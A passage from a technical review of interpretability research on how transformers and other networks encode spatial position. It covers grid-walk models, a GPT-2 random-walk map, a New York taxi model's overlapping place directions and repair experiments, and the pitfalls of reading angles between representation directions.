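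A code with a separate direction for every cell preserves just as much information as one with two axes, so preserving the information doesn't determine the code's shape. *Transformers learn factored representations* offers a reason why networks might learn the code with fewer dimensions. The researchers built each token from the outputs of five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. In a trained network with 120 dimensions, 11 held 95% of the variance, whereas the code for every combination would have needed 135 to hold that much. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for all 242, gave similar results.

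They then replaced some tokens at random, so that tracking the processes separately lost useful information. The networks still found the ten-dimensional code within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the networks later expanded the code to predict better.

On a grid, this result would imply separate subspaces for *x* and *y*, but not straight axes. A network could still give each row and each column its own direction within those subspaces. On a 4×4 grid, that code would have six dimensions, three for the rows and three for the columns. Straight axes would need only two, and a code with a separate direction for every cell would need fifteen. In the walkers, the axes are straight because each move adds the same vector wherever it happens.

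Distinct hidden states also don't guarantee that a network will treat places as distinct when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on walks along a line of five places. All five learned to make legal moves. The researchers then randomly labelled each place 0 or 1, briefly retrained each network on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other walks. They repeated this for 100 random labellings.

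The transformer scored 0.71 for places with different legal moves and 0.63 for places with the same ones, on a scale where 1 means the network fully distinguishes different places. The gap was statistically significant for every kind of network, so retrained networks tended to group the three middle places, where every move is legal. This is compatible with the obstacle test's result because that test uses the hidden state right after attention, while retraining works through the whole network, including the late layers, where the walkers' coordinates had already bent towards the next-step probabilities.

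### Recurrent networks with the same loss

The grid-walker researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which carry a single hidden state forward from move to move. The networks used two standard designs, LSTM and GRU, and had 16 to 256 hidden units. All came within 0.3% of the lowest possible loss, but in the reverse fit, the three geometric features explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in the averaged states.

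The recurrent networks closely resembled one another, but their CKA with the transformers was only about 0.5 to 0.7 for Walkers L and D, and lower for Walker O. So models that predict equally well can organise the same information differently, and the clean coordinate stage results partly from attention.

The comparison is a little uneven because a one-layer recurrent network has to use the same vector to store the position and produce the next prediction. Its state may therefore be closer in function to the transformer's state after the feed-forward step, where the linear fit is also worse. But in a two-layer recurrent network, the first layer doesn't feed the output directly, and its geometry was almost the same as the second layer's, so where the researchers measured probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

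Recurrent networks can add up movements. In *A Minimal Task Reveals Emergent Path Integration* (2026), a network moved its view in jumps around a two-dimensional scene and learned to predict what it would see after each one. Its hidden state added up the jumps to give a position and linked each object to its location.

A clean coordinate stage also does not mean that a network will generalise better. In the retraining test of Vafa and colleagues, the transformer did worse than the recurrent and related designs. Its labels for pairs of walks that ended at the same place had an agreement score of 0.48, compared with 0.78 for an LSTM. For walks that ended at different places, the scores were 0.68 and 0.92.

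### A map partway through GPT-2

The random-walk model of Baumgartner and colleagues had to learn both to track displacement and to match each walk's new cell names to places. They trained it on a million walks of 120 steps each, about the number of steps a random walk takes to visit all sixteen cells.

The network's accuracy on ordinary steps is weak evidence that it has a map, because it predicts a direction and the name of the cell it leads to, and going straight back to the previous cell is always legal. With two or three steps of context, accuracy was 100% and the network strongly favoured reversing. Accuracy fell to 71% at around eleven steps, then rose above 96% beyond thirty, while the preference for reversing almost disappeared. The network also scored 98.3% on 5×5 grids, which it had never seen in training, but retracing familiar steps could account for much of that.

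Loops are a stricter test. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next cell must be "aa", but the walk has never gone from dd to aa before, so the network can't copy the answer from an earlier step. It has to compute that the four moves cancel.

Erasing the earlier direction words at different layers showed where in the network this happens. For a simple step out and back, accuracy was 65% with erasure at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend to the second-to-last cell, which is all that a reversal needs. For longer loops, accuracy didn't jump to 100% until layer 8, by which point the network had moved the necessary information from the direction words to other tokens. The experiment can't show how the information was encoded there.

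The probe's R² of 0.93 doesn't establish the code's shape either, because a code with a separate direction for each cell could score just as well on familiar cells. Baumgartner and colleagues also cite the cosine of −0.04 as a sign of Cartesian coordinates. They describe it in the main text as the cosine between the top two principal components, which would be zero for any network, but their appendix shows that it is the cosine between the probe's two readout directions.

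The cosine of −0.04 means those vectors are nearly perpendicular, when they could have been oblique. But two unrelated directions would give about the same value, because GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large has a standard deviation of 0.036. The result is consistent with separate axes for *x* and *y*, and with many other codes.

The map-like plot of the first two principal components at layer 7 is better evidence, because no pair of components would stand out in a code with one equally strong, perpendicular direction per cell. But a code with many dimensions can also produce a map-like plot. Suppose each cell has its own direction, and the hidden state also contains the previous cell's direction at equal strength. Neighbouring cells then have more similar codes. If blocked moves leave the walker in place, the first two components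 of the 4×4 cell averages form a slightly distorted map of the grid but explain only 28% of the variance.

The LessWrong post *In-context learning of representations* disputes a similar result, in which a language model's hidden states came to resemble a grid as the model read a random walk over the grid's cells. The post argues that induction circuits, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, explain the model's success at the task more simply. Such copying can't close an unfamiliar loop, so the loop results are stronger evidence than the plot for a map in the random-walk model.

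The map doesn't last to the output. By layer 12 the cells form nine groups according to their legal moves: one for each corner, one for each side and one for the four central cells. After the name of a cell, the network has to predict a direction, which requires only the legal moves from that cell. Predicting the name of the cell that a move leads to requires the positions of earlier cells. A reasonable guess is that the middle layers keep coordinates for that purpose and the last layers discard them. The grid walkers show the same order, with a general description of place first and one specific to the next prediction afterwards.

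### Models trained on shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues trained the same architecture on a different task. The network first read a walk that visited all sixteen cells exactly once, then had to produce a shortest path between two of them. It was 100% accurate on contexts of that length and 0% accurate on contexts of any other length. On 5×5 grids it solved 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. Its hidden states for cells that mirror each other across the middle of the grid were almost identical, so it did not have a full map of the grid.

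The researchers then trained this network further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, still asking it for shortest paths. Its accuracy with random-walk contexts rose above 97%, and it solved 42% of paths on 5×5 grids and 17% on 6×6 grids. A noisy grid appeared in its early and middle layers, but by layer 12 the cells had collapsed into columns.

When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the direction words from the context, the performance of both shortest-path models recovered gradually over all twelve layers, without the sudden jump at layer 8. The researchers conclude that these models keep working from the list of moves instead of consolidating it into a map. This is plausible, but the random-walk model was closing loops in this test while the others were finding shortest paths, so some of the difference may come from the test task rather than from what the networks had learned.

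### Longer walks and less regular worlds

Averaging works well for short walks. The grid walkers had a context window of eight tokens, and the researchers did not test longer ones. In an unconstrained random walk, the typical size of *x*/*t* is 1/√(2*t*), or about 0.27 after seven steps and 0.027 after 700. After 700 steps, neighbouring cells differ by only 1/700 along an axis, so a network would need great precision to tell them apart. The taxi model of Beckmann and colleagues avoids this problem by updating its position estimate from recent positions rather than from all the moves.

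An average also ignores order, which matters when a walker can bump into a wall. At the eastern edge of a grid, a blocked step east followed by a step west leaves the walker one cell from the edge, while a step west followed by a step east returns it to the edge. Order also matters for instructions such as "turn right" and "go forward".

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) describes transformers in which each move rotates an internal position code by a learned angle. When the order of moves doesn't matter, the network can add up all the angles in parallel. Otherwise, it has to update the code one step at a time. On navigation and other formal tasks, the models generalised almost perfectly to conditions outside the training data, where standard designs failed.

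Worlds that wrap around cause a different problem. On a ring of five places, five steps east bring the walker back to the start, but the average of those steps still points fully east. To find the walker's position, the network would have to compute the remainder after dividing the displacement by five. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* found that transformers had trouble with this kind of modular counting, which recurrent networks handled easily.

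Experiments on small grids also can't show what happens when places outnumber dimensions, because GPT-2 small could give each of sixteen cells its own perpendicular direction using about 2% of its dimensions. These grids are also regular, so a step east always covers the same distance. In a city, blocks differ in length and streets bend or end, so the same moves can produce different displacements from different starting points. Adding one fixed vector per move would no longer give the right location, and the network would also need information about each place.

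## Codes with a separate direction for each place

Manhattan is harder to represent with a position code than a small grid. Many of its streets run one way, and a standard street map of it has 4,580 intersections. The largest transformer trained on that map has 1,600 dimensions, too few for every intersection to have a direction perpendicular to all the others. Almost every intersection still has its own direction, but the directions overlap. Two groups of researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether this transformer contains a coherent map of the city.

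### A taxi model that draws impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built their training data from New York taxi records. Each ride is a list of tokens giving the origin, the destination and then one of eight compass directions for each move. The data include no coordinates, and the moves don't name the intersections they lead to. They trained one transformer on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with simulated traffic delays, and one on 91 million random walks.

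On the usual tests, the random-walk model's top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy. But Vafa and colleagues argue that tests of a single move can miss serious errors. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

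Their definition of recovering a world model therefore covers whole continuations. For a taxi, a state is a pair: the current intersection and the destination. A model recovers the map if, after any route to a state, it can produce exactly the continuations that are legal from there. They turned this into two tests:

- *Compression* takes two routes to the same state, samples 30 continuations after one, and checks that every move in them has a probability above 1% after the other.
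- *Distinction* takes routes to two different states and checks whether the model separates the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

The random-walk model scored at least 0.99 on distinction but 0.50 on compression. When the continuations were only one move long, its compression score was 1.00.

They also drew the street map implied by 6,400 rides that the model generated. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever the moves fit them. When a move is illegal, it adds the false street that makes the most later moves legal. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that passed over others. The algorithm drew a much cleaner map from correct rides whose moves had been randomly relabelled at the model's error rate. When the researchers forced detours by replacing three-quarters of the moves with the legal move the model ranked lowest, only 51% of rides were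 valid. They concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### Thousands of overlapping directions

Beckmann and colleagues used the hidden states of the same random-walk model to compute a difference-in-means direction for each of 4,516 intersections. They then identified the taxi's location in new rides by finding the nearest mean hidden state. At layer 18 this was correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a fitted linear probe.

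Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the case where each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, but some decoder can still recover every feature. The taxi model's directions overlap more than the shortage of dimensions requires, because they occupy only a small part of the hidden state.

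| Intersection directions at layer 18 | Taxi model | Random directions in 1,600 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% linear dimension | 244 | |
| Participation ratio | 101 | |
| Mean absolute cosine between pairs | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| Mean angle to the nearest other direction | 48.1° | about 85° |

The dimension count and the angles are closely related. For unit vectors that average to zero,

participation ratio = 1 / (mean squared cosine over all pairs)

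where each vector also counts as a pair with itself. A participation ratio of 101 therefore implies a typical cosine of about 0.10. Squeezing the same number of directions into fewer effective dimensions has to increase the average overlap.

The nearest directions are closer together than the average explains. If 4,516 random directions filled only 244 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of each would still be about 77° away. In the taxi model it is 48.1° away, so the directions for particular intersections are much closer together than chance would produce.

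### Neighbours that share legal moves

Intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same next moves, a pattern that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves. When intersections are grouped by these sets and the directions in each group are averaged, 91.4% of intersections are closest to their own group's average. This figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection being scored, so an intersection alone in its group always matches. By a stricter measure, the intersection with the nearest direction has the same legal moves in 61.0% of cases.

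Geographic closeness matters less than legal moves. The researchers sorted the directions into 104 clusters and compared them with the legal-move groups and with 104 clusters of neighbouring intersections on the map. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.574 for legal moves and 0.192 for location. Location still has some effect among intersections with the same legal moves, where the mean cosine between directions was 0.290 for the geographically closest fifth of pairs and 0.213 for the farthest fifth.

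The mean cosine within a group is 0.234. For a large group of unit vectors, the mean cosine is approximately the squared length of the group's average, so about a quarter of a typical direction's squared length is shared across its group and the rest is specific to the intersection. The model can use the shared part to predict legal moves. In the last layers of the 4×4 grid model of Baumgartner and colleagues, cells with the same legal moves merged into one cluster. In the taxi model, intersections remain distinct at layer 18, although the legal moves are already readable there.

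Earlier work on superposition found other ways to pack features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that when a network has too few dimensions for all its features, those that rarely occur together tend to share a small set of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of the words in a text, and found that "December" and "Christmas" overlapped because they often appear together, so each helped the network reconstruct the other. A taxi is never at two intersections at once, so its position code can't benefit from this kind of overlap.

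Beckmann and colleagues propose that this packing protects against mistakes. The network is more likely to confuse two intersections whose directions are close together, but if both allow the same moves, the next move will still be legal. The failure analysis below supports the claim that the packing has this effect. It is less clear whether this protection is also why the packing arises, because the need to predict legal moves could produce the same arrangement without it.

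### Latitude and longitude in a code with hundreds of dimensions

The latitude and longitude probe described earlier reached its R² of 0.988 at layer 6, compared with about 0.5 in an untrained network, presumably because nearby places have slightly similar directions.

With a participation ratio of 101, any two perpendicular directions together hold at most √(2/101), or 14%, of the variance. Predicting the place directions at layer 18 from latitude and longitude could therefore explain at most 14% of their variance. The same fit explained most of the variance in the grid walkers' averaged states.

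The researchers also held out single intersections at random, not whole neighbourhoods, so the test was a fairly easy one.

Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses these coordinates. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from the goal compass, a separate circular code for the bearing to the destination. Computing a bearing presumably requires some information about both locations, but the model might get that information without using these two readout directions. A more direct test would be to shift the hidden state along the latitude direction and check whether the bearing encoded by the compass changes.

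### Edits that move the taxi

The evidence that the model uses the individual place directions is much stronger. In the teleportation test, the taxi is at an intersection *X*, one move from its destination. The researchers choose another intersection *T*, from which a different single move reaches the destination. At layer 11 they subtract 1.5 times the direction for *X*, add 1.5 times the direction for *T*, and check whether the model now predicts the move from *T* to the destination.

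The edit worked in 93.0% of 200 test scenes. The same result never occurred without an edit, and it occurred in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The full test covered 24,877 scenes and 4,202 intersections. For 94.0% of those intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes. On average, it raised the probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%.

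Edits along the weight vectors of a linear probe were less effective, succeeding at most 59.0% of the time. The best direction for reading a position is evidently not always the best one for changing it, and this was clearer in the shortest-path model. There, the probe identified the intersection in 92.3% of held-out states, compared with 53.9% for difference-in-means. But edits along the probe's directions teleported the taxi in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for difference-in-means.

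Teleportation tests one place at a time, so it doesn't show that the model represents which intersections a street connects. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added one intersection's direction to a neutral prompt, supplied a move, and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also fitted a linear map for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection from the hidden state. These maps were right 89.2% of the time on starting intersections held out from fitting, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the targets. The effect of a move on the position code therefore depends on the place, unlike in the grid walkers.

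In the past-position experiment, erasing the earlier positions reduced decoding accuracy to 14.8%, whereas erasing the direction vectors of the earlier moves left it at 99.0%. Keeping only the most recent past position gave 60.0% accuracy, keeping the last six gave 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty gave 99.2%. The model therefore computes its position mainly from a window of earlier positions and the latest move, which the researchers left intact. An error in the position code can likewise be passed on to later positions, although several correct positions in the window may outweigh it.

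### From a weak signal to an illegal move

To examine why the model makes illegal moves if its map is good, Beckmann and colleagues generated thousands of rides under the conditions that had produced the impossible streets. The origins and destinations were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model reached the destination on 81% of pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Most of the other failed rides presumably stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves, which would account for the 2024 study's figure of about 20% invalid rides.

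They split the hidden state at each move into a signal and noise. The signal *w* is the projection onto the direction of the true intersection. The noise is whatever else projects onto the directions of other intersections. Because the directions overlap, the true signal also activates a wrong intersection at angle θ by *w* cos θ. The wrong intersection becomes the more active of the two when

noise along its direction > *w*(1 − cos θ)

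The repair experiments restored the signal to a strength of 509. At that strength, it takes noise of 169 for a typical nearest neighbour (cosine 0.668) to score higher than the true intersection, and noise of 468 for an almost unrelated intersection (cosine 0.08) to do so. If the signal drops to 171, these thresholds fall to 57 and 157, so a weaker signal allows mistakes about less similar places.

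The measured slips fit this pattern. When the model recovered from a slip, the median signal was 360 and the wrong intersection had a cosine of 0.65 with the true one. The two intersections usually had the same legal moves, so the mistake did no immediate harm. As the signal weakened, the mistakes became more serious. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves into categories and tried to repair them by removing the noise from the position code while leaving the true signal in place.

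| Category | What happens in the position code | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong but somewhat similar intersection is most active | 25% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is most active, but others add illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| Full corruption | An almost unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 63% |
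| Give-up slip | A signal to stop the ride appears, along with high noise | 16% | 74% |

Strengthening the true signal also helped, removing 56% of the illegal probability in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. The researchers also caused failures by pushing correctly located states towards a wrong intersection that was already partly active. This made the top prediction illegal in up to 48% of cases, and each of those moves was legal at the wrong intersection. Random pushes of the greatest strength made the top prediction illegal in 12% of cases.

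The signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 to go make up 0.1% of states in held-out training rides and 5.4% of those in generated rides, but account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The signal is also weaker at intersections whose directions have many close neighbours, so crowding in the code directly contributes to the failures.

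Both repairs require the researcher to know the taxi's true position, so the model couldn't make them itself. They show that the later layers usually choose legal moves when the position code is clean. In a wider test, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move. This raised the share of generated rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. Localisation errors therefore contribute to all three problems, although much of the detour and compression failure remained.

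### Training data, width and objective

Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on five trained models. "Places decoded" is the share of intersections identified correctly in at least 90% of held-out states.

| Training data and objective | Width | Places decoded | 90% dimension | Nearest-neighbour angle | Closest to own legal-move group | Rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
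| Shortest paths | 768 | 12.7% | 162 | 35.9° | 41.0% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1,600 | 17.1% | 251 | 38.0° | 41.1% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 1,600 | 99.6% | 244 | 48.1° | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Random walks | 384 | 99.7% | 210 | 47.1° | 88.2% | 96.7% |
| Random walks, next-latent prediction | 384 | 99.9% | 183 | 42.2° | 84.7% | 97.3% |

The type of training data makes the largest difference. The two models with 1,600 dimensions have the same architecture. The one trained on noisy shortest paths processed more tokens, counting repeats, but its intersections are much harder to tell apart. Yet its 90% dimension is slightly higher, so the dimension count alone is a poor guide to the quality of a position code. Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect of training data in Othello, where a model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship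 games scored 0.00.

The effect of width is harder to judge. The narrower random-walk model made fewer illegal moves, but it trained for six passes through the data, while the wider one trained for only one. The angle between neighbouring directions is about the same in both models, even though the narrower one has less than a quarter as many dimensions.

The last model in the table comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier token, so it doesn't have to summarise the past in one hidden state. Next-latent prediction adds a second task to next-token prediction, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the next final-layer hidden state from the current one and the next token. Training also adjusts the transformer to make its hidden states predictable in this way. Teoh and colleagues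 prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the hidden state contains everything in the past that is relevant to predicting the future.

On the taxi data, the extra task reduced the effective rank of the final hidden states from 160.1 to 52.7. That rank reflects all the information in those states, including position. The 90% dimension of the place directions fell only from 210 to 183, so most of the compression probably affected other information, or happened in later layers than the ones where Beckmann and colleagues measured the position code. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead also produced a more compact state, with an effective rank of 57.7. That model and the next-latent model both succeeded on 95% of random detours, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.

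Beckmann and colleagues remark that better models have less superposed directions. This holds between the random-walk models and the shortest-path ones, but the next-latent model is an exception. It behaves the most reliably of the five and has the best score for predicting the next intersection (94.8%), yet its directions are closer together than those of the other two random-walk models. It also had the fewest slips, at 0.24% of moves compared with 0.56% for the ordinary narrow model and 1.52% for the wide one. Larger angles reduce interference only if the signal and noise stay the same.

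One of the street tests is less reliable on the narrow models. Adding an intersection's direction and a move brought the correct next intersection into the top five for 93.5% of streets in the wide model, but for only 39.7% in the narrow one and 17.5% in the next-latent one. The linear maps worked well on all three. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt, which contains only one past position, works badly for some models. The evidence that the narrow models represent streets therefore comes mostly from probes.

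### How the code expands during training

To see how the geometry develops, Beckmann and colleagues trained another narrow model on random walks and measured it at intervals.

| Training step | Nearest-neighbour angle | 90% dimension | Closest to own legal-move group | Places decoded | Legal moves exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4° | 1 | 32.2% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 700 | 21.8° | 34 | 62.6% | 3.8% | 38.6% |
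| 3,000 | 29.3° | 115 | 96.4% | 21.8% | 98.0% |
| 10,000 | 38.6° | 167 | 98.3% | 71.1% | 99.4% |
| 300,000 | 46.4° | 204 | 89.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

At first, almost all the differences between intersections lie along one line. By step 3,000, the model has grouped the intersections by their legal moves but can reliably identify only about a fifth of them. During the rest of training, the intersections within each group separate and the grouping loosens slightly.

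This order suggests that the packing starts as an easy way to predict the next move. Two intersections with the same legal moves lead to different streets, so telling them apart helps only with later predictions, and the model learns to do this more slowly. The sequence comes from a single run, so the timing could vary with the random seed.

### How much of the criticism survives

In both studies, the model makes mistakes that a correct map would rule out. By the 2024 definition, it has not recovered the map of Manhattan, because recovery requires it to allow exactly the legal continuations after every route. The reanalysis challenges the inference that an incoherent internal map causes these mistakes. Its teleportation results and repairs make that explanation hard to defend for the random-walk model, but not for the two models trained on shortest paths, which do have poor place codes.

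Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection, so the failures arose later, during the continuation. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model places the two routes at different intersections. A high score can also mislead. Early in the training run described above, the model completed only 1.8% of rides without an illegal move but still scored 0.404, because its predictions after both routes were similarly wrong. The original study paired compression with the distinction test to guard against this.

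Localisation errors might also explain why the drawn map looked worse than its control, though neither study tested this. Relabelling one move in a correct ride leaves the rest of the route intact, so a short false street can reconnect it. If a model encodes the wrong location, its next moves may fit another part of the city, and the algorithm would then need a longer false street to make them legal.

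Unusual rides can't fully explain the impossible streets. Vafa and colleagues also found them in maps drawn from 50,000 rides between origins and destinations typical of the training data, even though more than 95% of those rides were valid. A small number of localisation errors could have accumulated over many rides, but 43% of the illegal moves in the reanalysis came from outside the late-and-far states it emphasises.

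The behavioural tests still measure something that the geometry doesn't. The wide and narrow random-walk models have about equally readable place codes, and teleportation works for more intersections in the wide model. But the wide model makes illegal moves on 8.5% of generated rides, compared with 3.3% for the narrow one. Someone choosing between them for route planning would learn more from these error rates than from the map.

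The two studies also leave open whether the model would use its map for a new task. When Vafa and colleagues retrained other networks in 2025, the networks tended to treat places with the same legal moves alike, which the researchers regarded as a sign of an incomplete world model. The taxi model shows that a network can group places this way and still keep them distinct. But its answers on a new task could follow the legal-move groups, because the part of the code that places in a group share is the easiest to learn from a few examples. Retraining the taxi model to predict some arbitrary property of each intersection, as in the 2025 experiments, would test this.

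## The angles between directions for different spatial variables

The taxi model tends to confuse places whose directions are close together, and a network can also confuse whole variables, such as height and distance, when their directions are close. Researchers therefore often cite right angles between the directions for different variables as evidence that a network keeps those variables separate. But unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and different methods can give different angles for the same network.

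### Cosines, principal angles and chance

The cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v* is

cos θ = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, the mean absolute cosine is about √(2/(π*d*)). In the taxi model's 1,600 dimensions, this is 0.020, so two unrelated directions are typically within a degree or two of a right angle.

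The formula assumes that every direction is equally likely, but hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others, which increases the overlap expected by chance. Replacing *d* with the participation ratio gives a better estimate. The taxi model's place directions have a participation ratio of 101, so the formula gives 0.079, close to the measured 0.073.

Researchers can also measure the chance level by shuffling the labels and fitting again. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) did this for left–right readout directions in ten image encoders, networks that turn an image into a single vector. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the cosine ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 across encoders. The encoders have at least 512 dimensions, and the 95th percentile for random directions in a space that large would be below 0.09.

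Some variables take more than one direction to represent, and comparing their subspaces requires principal angles. The first principal angle between two planes is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the standard calculation. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of *U*′ are the same for the other, the singular values of *U*ᵀ*U*′ are the cosines of the principal angles.

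A floor and a wall have principal angles of 0° and 90°, because they share the direction of the line where they meet. Calling them perpendicular leaves out this shared direction. Two random planes in 512 dimensions have principal cosines of about 0.08 and 0.02 on average, and larger random subspaces overlap more. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, therefore compared its 16-dimensional subspaces with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same size.

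### One code can give several angles

Suppose a network encodes *x* and *y* in a plane, along unit vectors at 0° and 60°. A noise-free readout of *x* has to be perpendicular to the *y* vector, or it would pick up some of *y*, so it points at −30°. The readout of *y* has to be perpendicular to the *x* vector, so it points at 90°. The two readout directions are therefore 120° apart.

Noise moves the best linear readout directions back towards the encoding directions. If *x* and *y* are independent with a variance of 1, and every direction contains noise with a variance of about 0.87, the readout directions are 90° apart. With very strong noise, the angle between them approaches 60°, the angle between the encoding directions. Perpendicular readout directions, like those of the GPT-2 grid model, therefore don't show that the encoding directions are perpendicular.

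Correlated data can distort a difference-in-means direction. Suppose *x* and *y* have perpendicular unit encoding directions *a* and *b*, and the two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because most sampled routes run from south-west to north-east. When *x* is one unit above its average, *y* is on average half a unit above its own. The difference-in-means direction for *x* is then *a* + ½*b*, and the one for *y* is ½*a* + *b*. Their cosine is (½ + ½)/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, an angle of about 37°. The reverse fit, which predicts the hidden state from *x* and *y* together, would recover the 90° angle.

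The angle also depends on the choice of map axes. If the network encodes *x* twice as strongly as *y*, along perpendicular directions, a step north-east moves the hidden state by (2, 1) and a step south-east moves it by (2, −1). The cosine of the angle between these movements is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so the two diagonals are 53° apart in the hidden state although they are perpendicular on the map. Every flat code has at least one pair of perpendicular map axes whose encoding directions are also perpendicular. A researcher who tries enough pairs will find one, so a right angle is informative only if the axes were chosen in advance.

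### The choice of inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but training doesn't necessarily single it out. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that a language model's next-word probabilities depend only on the dot products between its final hidden state and a vector for each word. Doubling every final hidden state along one direction and halving every word vector along the same direction therefore leaves all predictions unchanged. But if that direction lies halfway between two perpendicular encoding directions, the angle between those two shrinks from 90° to 53°.

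Park and colleagues proposed an inner product that makes the directions for two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female. They estimated it from the statistics of the word vectors. With this inner product, the same direction can be used to measure a concept and to steer it. They also warn that an ordinary probe can pick up correlated concepts. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect whether a text is about men.

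This rule is designed to give freely varying concepts perpendicular directions, so finding a right angle between two of them is not a discovery. *x* and *y* can vary freely on an open grid, so their directions would be perpendicular whatever the network had learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the method produces right angles almost everywhere, including where they should not occur.

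The problem is most serious for the final hidden state, where a change to the word vectors can exactly cancel an invertible linear change to the state. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) worked out which measurements stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Any invertible linear change preserves the exact number of dimensions a code spans. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, principal angles and the participation ratio, provided researchers compute the directions from centred data.

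Yao and colleagues also show that whether an angle reflects what the network computes depends on where in the network one measures it. Attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors, and in its standard form one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix, and the keys by a matching one, without changing the network's output. The network's computation therefore doesn't determine the angles among queries or among keys. These multiplications don't affect the residual stream, so one can still measure angles between position directions there. Where such changes can alter an angle, Yao and colleagues want evidence that the angle recurs across training runs before anyone claims it holds for more than one trained network.

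### Height and distance in vision-language models

In photographs, an object's height in the image is related to its distance from the camera. For objects on flat ground seen by a level camera, the distance below the horizon in the image is proportional to 1/depth, so an object 10 metres away appears one-fifth as far below the horizon as one 2 metres away. Because farther objects on the ground appear higher, a model can often answer questions about distance by comparing heights.

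In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, take this shortcut. They tested Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B before and after further training on 80,000 to 2 million spatial examples. They also tested Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, and RoboRefer-2B, which shares NVILA's base but was trained on more than 20 million samples, some with depth images.

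Their method uses pairs of questions about the same image, such as "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?" They record the hidden state at the last token of each question, in one intermediate layer, and subtract the first from the second. This removes most of the effect of the image and the wording, so the difference should mainly reflect the reversed relation. For distance, the benchmark has four-choice questions instead of direct comparisons, so they build the pairs from the correct object and one of the wrong options.

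They computed two measures from these difference vectors. Axis coherence reverses the vectors for one of the two opposite relations, such as "close", and then averages the cosine over all pairs of vectors on the axis. The entanglement index compares the average vectors for four relations:

index = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

In these models, the average vectors for opposite relations point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the index is approximately the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". A value of 0.55 means an angle of about 57°. The opposition is weak evidence about the network, because swapping the two questions in a pair reverses the difference vector and turns an "above" example into a "below" example.

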